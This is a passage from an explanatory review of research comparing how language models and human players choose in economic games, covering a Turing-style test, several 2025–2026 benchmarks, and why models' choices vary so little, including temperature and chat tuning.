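Mei and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt would change the choices. GPT-3.5's average dictator gift rose from $35.2 to $46.2 when they asked it to explain its decision, and to $41.7 when they mentioned a game host who hands over the money. The statistical evidence for the game host effect is weak (p = 0.046, in a study with many such comparisons). GPT-4 gave $50 under both changes, and also when told to act as a mathematician, a journalist or an investment fund manager.

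GPT-4's choices varied much more when it played the responder in the ultimatum game. It accepted $1 in most sessions when told to act as a mathematician, but demanded $50 in most when told to act as a legislator. When the prompt gave the proposer's gender, GPT-4 asked for more on average, with no clear difference between men and women. Its median demand fell to $15 if it had already played the proposer in the same session.

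The dictator results alone suggest that GPT-4 has a fixed disposition that prompts can hardly change. The responder results suggest that its choice was balanced between two answers under the default prompt, and that a few extra words could shift it towards one of them. Mei and colleagues call their tests of framing and learning far from systematic, and these tests don't settle which description better fits GPT-4 in the other games.

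### The Turing test, step by step

In the test that Alan Turing proposed, a person questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a test of this kind with human interrogators. Mei and colleagues had no interrogator and no conversation. Their test compares single choices by how common they are among people:

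1. Draw one choice at random from the model's answers in a given role.
2. Draw one choice at random from the human players in the same role.
3. Look up how common each choice is among the human players.
4. The model wins if its choice is the more common one, loses if it is the less common one, and ties if the two are equally common, usually because they are the same choice.

The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each role. As a benchmark, they also compared people with other people, which gave 39.5% wins, 21.1% ties and 39.5% losses on average across the roles. Against this benchmark, GPT-4 passed with 45.2% wins, 23.5% ties and 31.3% losses, and GPT-3.5 failed with 30.0% wins, 24.7% ties and 45.3% losses.

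The prisoner's dilemma is the easiest case to check by hand because it has only two choices. In the first round, 54.9% of people defect, so defecting counts as the more human choice. GPT-4 loses when it cooperates and the person defects, which happens in 0.917 × 0.549, or 50.3%, of draws. It wins when it defects and the person cooperates, which happens in 0.083 × 0.451, or 3.8%. The remaining 45.9% are ties. Cooperation does badly even though 45% of people choose it, because it is slightly less common than defection.

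A model can also do better than people without resembling them. Write p(x) for the share of people who make choice x, and let m be the most common human choice. Then

p(m) ≥ p(y) for every choice y,

so a model that always plays m can never lose. If no other choice is equally common, it ties with probability p(m) and wins the rest of the time. GPT-4 did exactly this as ultimatum proposer. Its constant offer of $50 is the most common human offer, made by 33.9% of people, and it won 66.1% of the draws, tied 33.9% and lost none. A model that reproduced the human distribution perfectly would lose as often as it won. When GPT-4 beats the human benchmark, this means that it picks common choices more reliably than people do, and a population that behaved like GPT-4 would look nothing like the human one.

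A model's result on the test also depends little on how close its average is to the human average. In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave nearly twice the human average but won more often than it lost (45.6% against 33.9%). GPT-3.5's gifts were much closer to the average, but it lost 75.4% of the time because few people give the amounts it chose. A model that always gave the exact human average of about $26 would probably do badly too. In the trust game, GPT-4's average investment was close to the human average, but it lost 65.2% of the draws because people tend to send much more or much less than half.

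Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* adapts the test for another purpose and counts a model as passing if it wins or ties in more than half of the comparisons. GPT-3.5 won or tied 54.7% of the time in the original test, so it would have passed by that rule. Mei and colleagues judged that it had failed because people matched against other people win or tie 60.6% of the time.

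### An interrogator who knows the model

The interrogator in this test knows how people behave but knows nothing about the model. In a footnote, Mei and colleagues consider an interrogator who knows both distributions and works out how likely each choice is to have come from the model. They left this version out because it departs from what Turing described. They note that the better-informed interrogator would identify a model that always makes the most common human choice, even though such a model never loses the original test.

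GPT-4's dictator gifts show how large the difference is. Suppose the interrogator sees one gift from GPT-4 and one from a person, and knows that GPT-4 always gives $50. The interrogator can then identify GPT-4 with certainty unless the person also gave $50, in which case they have to guess. About 20.6% of people give $50, so the interrogator is certain in 79.4% of pairs and guesses correctly in half of the rest, for a total of about 90%. In the original test, GPT-4 won more draws than it lost with the same gifts.

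An interrogator who saw several choices at once could do well even without having heard of GPT-4, because the chance that thirty randomly chosen people would all give $50 is far below one in a billion billion. The original test uses a single choice, so a lack of variety cannot affect the result. That result supports only the claim that a typical choice by GPT-4 is one that many people make.

### More generous than most, but not unusual

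According to the study's abstract, where the chatbots' behaviour differs from that of average people, it falls towards the altruistic and cooperative end of the human distribution. The University of Michigan School of Information titled its news item *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024). Many readers will picture a model at the extreme of human behaviour, as generous as the kindest people.

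That picture is wrong for the dictator game, where GPT-4's $50 is twice the human median of $25 but also the second most common human gift. This follows from the Turing test results. GPT-4 tied in 20.6% of the draws, so about that share of people gave $50. It lost in 33.9%, so that share gave an amount more common than $50. There can be only one such amount, because two would together make up more than 41% of the gifts. That amount is almost certainly $0.

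GPT-4 is not at the far end of the human distribution in the other games either. Its contribution to the public project is about a quarter of a standard deviation above the human average. As investor, it sends half, while a sizeable group of people send everything. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, it makes the same move as 45% of people. As banker, its average return is about three quarters of a standard deviation above the human average, compared with 1.1 standard deviations for its gift in the dictator game.

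GPT-4 usually picks a common choice from the generous half of the human range. But even if each choice is common, it might be unusual for one person to give half as dictator, offer half as proposer, cooperate at once and return $100 as banker. To find out, researchers would need people who played all of these games, and in the later MobLab selection only 1,734 people had played five or more of the ten roles.

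Calling the chatbots "altruistic" also goes beyond what their choices establish. On the personality questionnaire, GPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32.4% of respondents, and GPT-3.5 higher than 17.2%. Mei said in an interview on the Michigan page that the games let researchers probe a chatbot's preferences beyond what it says, but a gift of hypothetical dollars is also text the chatbot writes in reply to a prompt, with nothing at stake. The questionnaire and the games give different impressions of the same model, and the study doesn't show which would better predict how it acts when its choices have consequences.

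### The limits of the study

Mei and colleagues say that their human players are students and that other populations should be studied next. They describe the two chatbots as a snapshot of a fast-changing technology and offer the results to illustrate a method rather than to describe AI in general. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences article *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, Jackson adds that it is unclear how stable the behaviour will be or how the bots would act in other situations.

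Besides the two snapshots, the researchers tested the free and paid versions of ChatGPT on the web. The free version behaved much like GPT-3.5. The paid version matched GPT-4 as dictator, giving $50 every time, but behaved quite differently as investor and responder. As an investor it most often sent only $10, while GPT-4 sent $50. As a responder it accepted $1 in the great majority of sessions, while GPT-4 had a large second group of sessions at $50. The researchers date these web sessions to February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the paid version was probably running an earlier model.

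## Where later models fall

The choices of most models from 2025 and 2026 still vary less than people's do, as GPT-4's did in 2023, but these models are not all generous. Some cooperate every time in the prisoner's dilemma while others almost never do, and the same model can be generous in one game and selfish in another.

### Twelve small models against human averages

SILICA, a set of tests that Bin Tareaf released with a preprint in August 2026, compares models with published figures for human players in several games. He tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a single consumer graphics card. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each model played against copies of itself at a temperature of 0.7. Most completed 30 runs of each repeated game and six 50-game runs of the one-shot games.

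Bin Tareaf decided before the first run how close a model had to come to the human average to count as a match. A model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for

model average − human average

lies between −ε and ε. The margin ε is 5 percentage points for dictator gifts and ultimatum offers, and 10 points for public goods contributions. The confidence interval is the range of differences that the data leave plausible, so a model fails if its average is too far from the human one, or if its runs vary too much to tell. This is stricter than an ordinary significance test, in which noisy data make it easier to conclude that a model and people do not differ.

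| Choice | Human value | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Public goods contribution, round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |

A model can fail the dictator test by giving either more or less than people do on average, so the result does not show that the models were generous. It also does not show that their gifts were unusual, because the two most common human gifts, nothing and half, would fail the same test.

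The ultimatum offers have a similar problem. Eight models offered between 47% and 60% on average, and three offered only 20% to 22%. Many of the eight failed by offering about half, which is what people offer most often. The one model that passed, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 40% in every run, so it matched the human average but showed no sign of the human spread.

The models matched human play best in the first round of the public goods game, but diverged from it afterward. People contribute less as the rounds go by, whereas seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same amount. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, went from 50% to 99%. Only Qwen3-32B declined, from a starting contribution of 15%. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple simulation of players who contribute more when others do, and their contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much like people's.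 A model's match in round one may therefore come from a tendency to choose the middle of the range, as GPT-4 seemed to do.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated in 73% to 100% of rounds, and the other two in 0% and 7%. A simple learning rule from 1995, which repeats moves more often after they score well, cooperated in 42% of rounds, which is within the human range. The models' results may be extreme partly because each model played against copies of itself. A cooperative model therefore always had a cooperative partner and no defections to retaliate against, while people play with both cooperative and uncooperative partners.

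Bin Tareaf worked alone and posted his plan publicly about three hours before the first run, but he didn't file a frozen registration. His human benchmarks are mostly averages from studies of university students in rich Western countries. The only reasoning-trained model among the twelve is a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it completed only part of the tests. None of the twelve is a frontier system, so the results show how much small models differ from one another but not how large commercial models behave.

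A separate study, however, did find that models' contributions failed to decline. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The working draft covers 360 combinations of settings, with 24 simulated groups of four in each public goods setting to match the human experiment. At every size, the models' contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds, while people's fell. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round when the prompt announced it.

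Instruction-tuned versions also started with higher contributions than the base versions, which were trained only to predict text. In this family of models, some of the initial generosity therefore seems to come from instruction tuning.

Teo contrasts his results with a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, which ran 25 models from several companies through 38 games. Those models' cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48, and the models switched to defection in the last round of a finite game. Teo's models did not, so even last-round defection, a basic feature of strategic play, depends on the model or the setup.

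### Frontier models against MobLab players

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compare large commercial models with the same pool of MobLab players as the 2023 study. The team includes all four researchers from that study. They tested 20 models, nine of them proprietary: three Claude models from Anthropic, four GPT models from OpenAI and two Gemini models from Google. The newest, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, came out in July 2026.

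In the test closest to the 2023 study, the prompt tells the model it is a player in an economics game, explains the rules and asks for one choice. It does not ask the model to imitate people. The evaluation uses 200 choices per game.

The benchmark reports how far apart the model's choices and the human choices are, but not which are higher. Its measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one set of choices would have to shift to become the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model gives the same answer c every time, the distance is the average of

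|x − c|

over all the human choices x. This makes it possible to work out what some of the models must have done.

In the dictator game, all nine proprietary models have a distance of 25.8, so each very likely gave one fixed answer. That answer is probably $50, which GPT-4 gave under similar instructions. The average gift among MobLab players is $25.7, so a model that always gave $50 would be at least 24.3 away, and slightly more because some people give more than half. But a model that always gave nothing would be 25.7 away, so the distance alone can't distinguish a model that splits evenly from one that keeps everything.

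The prisoner's dilemma is easier to interpret because it has only two moves. All three Claude models have a distance of 57.0, the largest of any model. A model that made the same move every time would get this figure if 57% of the sampled people made the other move. In the full MobLab data, 54.9% of people defect in the first round, so the Claude models almost certainly cooperated every time.

By the same reasoning, a model that always defected would have a distance of 43.0. GPT-5.4 and the two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, have distances of 42.0, 42.5 and 43.0, so they either defected almost every time or cooperated about 85% of the time.

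Another task in the benchmark suggests that the three newer GPT models mostly defect. The researchers show the model a person's moves in other games, then count how often its move in the dilemma differs from that person's. Always defecting would give an error rate of about 45%, and always cooperating about 55%. The three GPT models had error rates of 44% to 45%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 56%.

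Huang and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as the strongest GPT model without reasoning training. Its distance of 44.5 is larger than always defecting would produce, so it must have cooperated in about 87% of its choices.

The next table compares three GPT models with an imaginary player who always makes the lowest choice, which means giving, sending or returning nothing, accepting $1, or defecting. This player's figures are calculated from the MobLab averages and, in the dilemma, from the 43% of sampled people who cooperated.

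| Game and role | Always the lowest choice | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 25.7 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Ultimatum responder | 33.9 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Trust game investor | 42.0 | 47.1 | 37.9 | 24.7 |
| Trust game banker | 39.6 | 19.6 | 37.1 | 27.2 |
| Public goods | 44.5 | 21.3 | 41.8 | 12.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43.0 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

GPT-5.4's distance is close to this imaginary player's in every row. A very generous model could have the same distance in some games, but is unlikely to match it in so many. GPT-5.4 therefore probably contributes and returns little or nothing in most cases. If it still gives $50 in the dictator game, it splits the money evenly when the other player can't respond and plays selfishly in most of the other games.

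The banker's prompt may have contributed to this, because it states that each player's goal is to earn more. But GPT-4.1 was given the same sentence, and its choices were much further from the selfish one. In the public goods game, the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, released four months after GPT-5.4, are also much closer to people's.

Gemini 3.1 Flash is at the other extreme. Its distance as investor is 57.8, close to the distance of about 58 for a model that always sent the full $100. In the public goods game its distance is 53.7, close to the 55.5 for a model that always contributed everything. It also cooperated in about 97% of its choices in the dilemma. In these games it is at the cooperative end of the human range, unlike GPT-4 in 2023.

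### Agreement with people

Some models' choices come close to the human distribution in particular games. As investor, GPT-5.6 Terra has a distance of only 7.1. The amounts that people send have a standard deviation of about $36, so a model that always sent the same amount between $0 and $100 would have a distance of at least 13. Terra's choices as investor must therefore have varied, in roughly the way that human choices do, but there is no sign that its dictator gifts varied.

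When they propose splits in the ultimatum game, the nine proprietary models are between 8.7 and 16.5 away from the human distribution. These distances are fairly small, but a model that always offered half would also be close, because so many people offer half.

Bin Tareaf found the closest match to human choices in another game, where two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20. Players receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other. Qwen3-32B's choices differed from the human distribution by just over half a unit on average. The three smaller Qwen3 models were further away, and the smallest was the furthest. Larger Qwen3 models were not closer to people in the final round of the public goods game, where the two smallest models contributed everything and the largest contributed nothing.

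Newer models are not consistently closer to the human distribution. Averaged over nine game roles, the distance from human choices was 27.5 for GPT-4.1, 31.4 for GPT-5.4 and 24.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The distance rose slightly from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest proprietary model at 21.3, but DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, was closer at 16.9. Two random samples of people would differ by about 2.

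The same models described human behaviour much better when Huang and colleagues asked them to state the full distribution of human choices. The average distance fell to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model asked to play a game has no particular reason to choose as a random person would, even if it knows how people choose.

### How narrow the choices still are

Huang and colleagues also compared the spread of the models' answers with that of human answers. For the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation was 0.53 to 0.70 times the human one. For Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, it was 0.93 times. These ratios are averages over nine tasks, only three of which involve games. In several of the tasks, the model also answers about a different person each time, which adds variation. The ratios are therefore weak evidence of how much a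 model varies when it plays the same game repeatedly, and the dictator results suggest that it may not vary at all in that case.

Identical answers do not always mean that a model has a rigid preference. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on a probability problem. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and one of them has recently performed surgery. The model estimates the probability that this person is the doctor. Claude answered 420 times at a temperature of 1. When the researchers began by asking how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its estimates were 100%. When they asked that question at the end, the estimates varied, with a median of 95%.

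The order matters because the models almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. Once Claude has said this, 100% is the only consistent answer to the later question, which is why its answers stop varying. The dictator game has no correct answer, so this explanation does not apply to a model that gives $50 every time.

### Trust and repayment

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard on the trust game. They collected the answers between November 2023 and January 2024, so the study is further evidence about the earlier generation of chatbots. They used the ordinary web versions and collected 600 to 700 one-shot games from each. The human data were 492 choices made by 82 women in an earlier experiment on testosterone.

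Each player started with 12 points, and the sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. People and all three chatbots sent about half on average, with no significant difference between them. As receivers, the chatbots returned 23% to 32% of what they had, compared with 17% for people. These percentages look low beside the usual human figure of 37% because they are shares of a total that includes the receiver's own 12 points. If the sender transfers 8 points, the receiver gets 24 after tripling and has 36 in total. Returning 17% of that total means giving back about 6 points, or a quarter of the tripled amount.

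The standard deviation of the human choices was twice that of each chatbot's choices. However, the researchers asked each chatbot to play 30 games against itself in a single request. Each answer could depend on earlier ones in the same reply, so the answers may have varied more or less than they would have in separate sessions.

The pattern of generous repayment did not hold when the same partners played six rounds. In the first round, ChatGPT-4 returned 51% and people returned 34%, but Claude and Bard returned only 17% to 21%. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders increased their next transfer by about 14 points, while ChatGPT-4 hardly reacted.

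Ou and colleagues then asked the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish people. In the one-shot game, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% as a selfish player and 73% as an unselfish one. Changing the persona affected the choices 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot. A chatbot's default choice is thus only one of many it can readily make, so a comparison based on the default is limited evidence about its goals.

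### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning-trained models write out a long chain of steps before answering, which could lead them to the selfish choice in games like these. Teo cites two 2025 papers, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning*, for the finding that reasoning-trained models free-ride more in public goods games. Free-riding means contributing little while benefiting from what others put in.

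The results for the GPT models fit this finding. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4.1 cooperated most of the time, while the reasoning-trained GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 probably defected nearly every time. But these models differ in much more than reasoning. GPT-4.1 was also just as far from people as GPT-5.4 when responding to offers in the ultimatum game, where both seem to accept $1.

Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma experiment is cleaner because it compares a single model with itself. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round, but when he asked it to reason step by step before answering, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points. This shows that written reasoning can reverse a model's choice, although the result comes from one small model, and prompting a model to reason is not the same as training it to.

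Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, found more complicated results. They had models play ten rounds of the trust game as the sender, with $10 per round. The receiver was a program that returned a fixed share of the tripled money. The prompt described the model as a helpful, profit-maximizing or risk-seeking assistant and stated that the receiver would be the same in every round.

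The study reports each model's earnings as a share of the maximum possible. When the receiver returns half, the sender gains 50 cents on each dollar sent, so a sender who sends all $10 ends the round with the maximum of $15. DeepSeek-R1 earned 90% of the maximum under the profit-maximizing instruction, or $13.50 per round, so it must have sent $7 on average. The table gives the average amounts sent by four models, calculated this way.

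| Model | Profit-maximizing | Helpful | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (no reasoning training) | $4.90 | $5.50 | $8.50 |
| o1-mini (reasoning-trained) | about $0 | $6.70 | $9.40 |
| o3-mini (reasoning-trained) | about $0 | $9.40 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning-trained) | $7.00 | $9.10 | $9.70 |

People typically send about half, or $5 here. When the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, every reasoning-trained model in the table sent more than that, and more than GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning training therefore does not make a model selfish under every prompt. OpenAI's two reasoning-trained models followed the prompt's description to an extreme. Changing "helpful" to "profit-maximizing" moved o3-mini from sending almost everything to sending nothing.

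Sending nothing was also a poor way to maximize profit. With a receiver that returned half of the tripled money, o1-mini and o3-mini earned about $100 over ten rounds when they could have earned $150. With a receiver that returned all of it, they could have earned $300, but o1-mini ended with about $100 and o3-mini with about $120. In its written reasoning, o1-mini treated the exchange as a one-shot game even though the prompt said otherwise. It received nothing because it sent nothing, and then took this as a reason to keep sending nothing.

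DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the same selfish solution, but the model often sent some money to test the receiver. In one transcript it calculated that sending money is profitable if the receiver returns more than a third of what arrives, noted that people in experiments often do, and sent all $10. It did well partly because it drew on the literature on the game. Reasoning can thus lead a profit-maximizing model towards trust as well as away from it.

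The instruction to reason also had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini in this study, in contrast to the large change in Qwen3-8B. Extreme choices are not always selfish. When instructed to seek risk, o3-mini sent all $10 in every round to a receiver that never returned anything.

Huang and colleagues found another case in which the textbook solution is not the best strategy. In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, everyone picks 0. Real players pick higher numbers, so winning depends on predicting how far they will reason. GPT-4.1 won 17% of its sessions against recorded human players, while the reasoning-trained GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 models won 8% to 11%.

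Reasoning often moves models' choices towards the selfish textbook solution, especially when the prompt asks for profit. It has not reliably moved them towards the choice that earns the most money, because that choice depends on what the other players do.

### Positions relative to people

The table lists where each type of model falls. The entries from Huang and colleagues are inferred from distances, and the amounts from Li and colleagues are inferred from earnings.

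| Model type | Game | Position relative to people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | Dictator | None within 5 points of the average; could be above or below | Bin Tareaf |
| Small open-weight models | Ultimatum, proposer | Eight of 12 above the average, three far below, one equal | Bin Tareaf |
| Small open-weight models | Public goods | Eight of 11 close in round 1, none in round 10 | Bin Tareaf |
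| Small open-weight models | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Ten of 12 above the human range, two below | Bin Tareaf |
| Nine proprietary models, 2025–2026 | Dictator | One fixed gift, probably half, which is more than most people give | Huang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 | Prisoner's dilemma, round 1 | Far above: cooperate every time | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 (reasoning-trained) | Prisoner's dilemma, round 1 | Probably far below: almost always defect | Huang and colleagues |
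| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Trust investor, public goods | Far above: gives nearly everything | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (reasoning-trained) | Trust investor | Close, with a similar spread | Huang and colleagues |
| ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, 2023–2024 | One-shot trust game | Send about the same, return more | Ou and colleagues |
| o1-mini and o3-mini, profit-maximizing prompt | Ten-round trust game, sender | Far below: send almost nothing | Li and colleagues |
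| o1-mini and o3-mini, helpful prompt | Ten-round trust game, sender | Above: send $6.70 and $9.40 of $10 | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, profit-maximizing prompt | Ten-round trust game, sender | Above: sends about $7 of $10 | Li and colleagues |

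## Why a model's choices vary so little

GPT-4 gave $50 in every valid dictator session. This may be a sign of optimizing, since a player who always picks the best option gives the same answer every time, but identical answers can have other causes. The comparison with people may be uneven, the software may suppress variation, or training may narrow a model's answers whatever the question. The model may also give the answer most people approve of, or look consistent only because researchers kept using the same prompt.

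### One player asked thirty times

Thirty answers from one model are more like one person's repeated choices than like many people's single choices. The ten imaginary dictators in the earlier example gave $0, $0, $0, $10, $20, $30, $40, $50, $50 and $60. If each of them gave the same amount every time they played, repeated choices from any one of them would show none of the variation in the group.

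If an experimenter asks each of the ten people once, their answers average $26 with a standard deviation of $22, close to the MobLab players' $25.7 and $21.7. If the experimenter instead asks one of them thirty times, the answers are identical and the standard deviation is zero. The group's spread comes entirely from differences between people. A model that always gives $50 is as consistent as each of these people.

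Suppose instead that everyone picks one of those ten amounts at random each time they play. One person's thirty gifts would then also have a standard deviation of about $22, and a model that always gave the same amount would vary much less than a typical person.

People's choices differ from one another's, but each person's choices also vary over time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses the answers of 2,057 people to 49 questions on two occasions. Stable differences among people made up about 61% of the variance in their answers, and differences that did not last between occasions made up the other 39%. If dictator gifts divided in the same way, one person's repeated gifts would have a standard deviation of about $13.5. GPT-3.5's gifts in 2023 had the same standard deviation, so it may have varied about as much as one person does. GPT-4's gifts would still vary less than one person's. This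 comparison is rough, because gifts may be more or less stable than answers to those 49 questions.

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to count each model as one player. Across the twelve small models that Bin Tareaf tested, the models' average ultimatum offers have a mean of 42.5% and a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, compared with 44.1% and 20 points for the MobLab players. The models' cooperation rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma vary even more. A good deal of the variation missing within each model therefore appears between models, although these twelve are not a representative sample and seven belong to the Qwen family.

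Even so, some models probably vary less than one person does. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used survey questions rather than games. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions, called personas, of 14,000 respondents to a European survey, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The personas explained only 19% of the variance in the real people's answers. Asking a model again with the same persona produced variation equal to only 12% of the remaining 81%, or about a tenth of all human variance. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, changes in people's answers between occasions made up nearly four tenths of the variance. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that uneven counting is not the whole explanation.

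### Temperature

Temperature is the most obvious suspect, because a low setting makes any model repeat itself. Before sampling, a model gives each possible token a raw score. If the scores of two tokens differ by g, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring token at temperature T are

e^(g/T) to 1.

Doubling the temperature halves the exponent. This makes a big difference when g is small, but too little difference when g is very large.

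*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) measures the gap between the logits of GPT-4o's possible answers. When asked in one task to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls at a temperature of 1. On some tasks of this kind, the gap was more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one at that temperature. At a temperature of 2, the highest the interface allows, a gap of 14 would still give odds of about 1,100 to one. Recovering the 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17.

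*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* also shows that temperature is not the main cause of the low variation. Each model made 100 choices at its default temperature in each of five roles from the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games. The last column of the table gives the average standard deviation as a share of the range of possible choices.

| Player | Temperature | Average standard deviation |
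|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 21.8% |
| People (MobLab) | none | 23.1% |

Temperature does not explain the differences between models. GPT-4o ran at the highest temperature but varied about a quarter as much as Llama. As dictator, GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 sessions, and as responder in the ultimatum game it accepted $1 in all 100. The same researchers found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no difference to how consistently the models divided a budget, although that test did not include the games.

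Llama's choices varied almost as much as the whole human population's, so they probably varied more than a typical person's. This variation did not make them especially humanlike, since Llama failed the single-choice Turing test in two of the five roles, more than any of the other three models.

### Training that narrows the answers

GPT-4o also repeats itself when it has no reason to prefer one answer. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%. 42 is no better a random number than 41, so the repetition isn't evidence that the model was pursuing a goal. The same could be true of the repeated choice of $50 in the dictator game.

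Much of this repetition comes from chat tuning. Jang and colleagues asked three base models and their tuned versions to sample from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 choice. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested distribution. On average, this share rose after tuning from 19% to 34% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 20% to 45% for Mistral-7B and from 20% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were not good at the task either, and tuning made Llama better at the 70/30 choice.

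Two further tests suggest that the tuning, rather than extra training in general, is responsible. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, the error grew with each stage of tuning, from 24% to 32%, 41% and 44%. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on text and code, but no tuning to follow instructions, did slightly better than the original base model.

Jang and colleagues also added the tuning gradually. They took the difference between the tuned and untuned parameters and added a quarter of it to the untuned model, then half, and so on. The more they added, the more concentrated the answers became, even when they went 25% beyond the released model.

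*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the exact probability of each answer instead of sampling. It compares 15 pairs of base and tuned models on the task of choosing a number from 1 to 30. One base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 18%. Its tuned version chose 15 with a probability of 99.3% and almost never chose 17, so tuning had replaced the base model's most likely answer instead of making it more likely. If something similar happens in the dictator game, the amount a tuned model always gives may be a poor guide to what the base model would most often have given.

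Choosing random numbers is very different from dividing money. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used games of cooperation to compare seven open-weight model families at three stages of training: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds.

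*Coopshift* found that tuned models cooperated less than base models. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, base models cooperated 54% of the time on average when the rewards for cooperating were highest, compared with 16% after the first stage of tuning and 12% after the second. In the public goods game with the highest return, the figures were 60%, 43% and 42%. Chat tuning therefore does not make models more cooperative in every setting, though Teo found that tuned Qwen models contributed more at the start of the public goods game than their base versions did. These results are compatible because Teo's finding concerns the start of the game, while the *Coopshift* averages cover 200 rounds.

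Choices between two moves vary most when both are equally common, so the pooled choices vary less when cooperation drops from 54% to 12%. But these figures are averages over seven model families. An average of 54% could come from models that each play at random, or from some models that nearly always cooperate and others that nearly always defect. Liu and colleagues report average cooperation but not how much each model's choices varied.

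The base models' choices vary more than the tuned models' do, but they may not be more human-like. The base models' cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54% as the benefit of cooperating fell from 2.4 times its cost to 1.1 times. If they were choosing nearly at random, tuning removed noise rather than a range of human motives. To test this directly, researchers could have base and tuned versions each play a one-shot dictator game many times, then compare the full distributions of the amounts they give.

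### The approved answer

Chat tuning rewards answers that people approve of, and an even split is the answer most people approve of in the dictator game. GPT-4 may therefore have been reproducing a social norm when it gave $50.

This requires the norm to stay the same when a language model makes the decision. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how appropriate 11 ways of splitting £10 were. Half rated the splits as choices by a human dictator, and half as choices by a language model acting on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate instead of their own view.

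People rated offers from the language model as less appropriate than the same offers from a person, but the most common response did not change. Niszczota and Antoniou describe an equal split as the norm in this game, so a model that gives half does what people consider most appropriate for both people and models.

A shared norm does not make people's choices uniform, because they differ in how much they care about it. The study describes a simple way to write this down. A player who falls short of the norm c* by choosing c gets the utility

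x − γ(c* − c)²,

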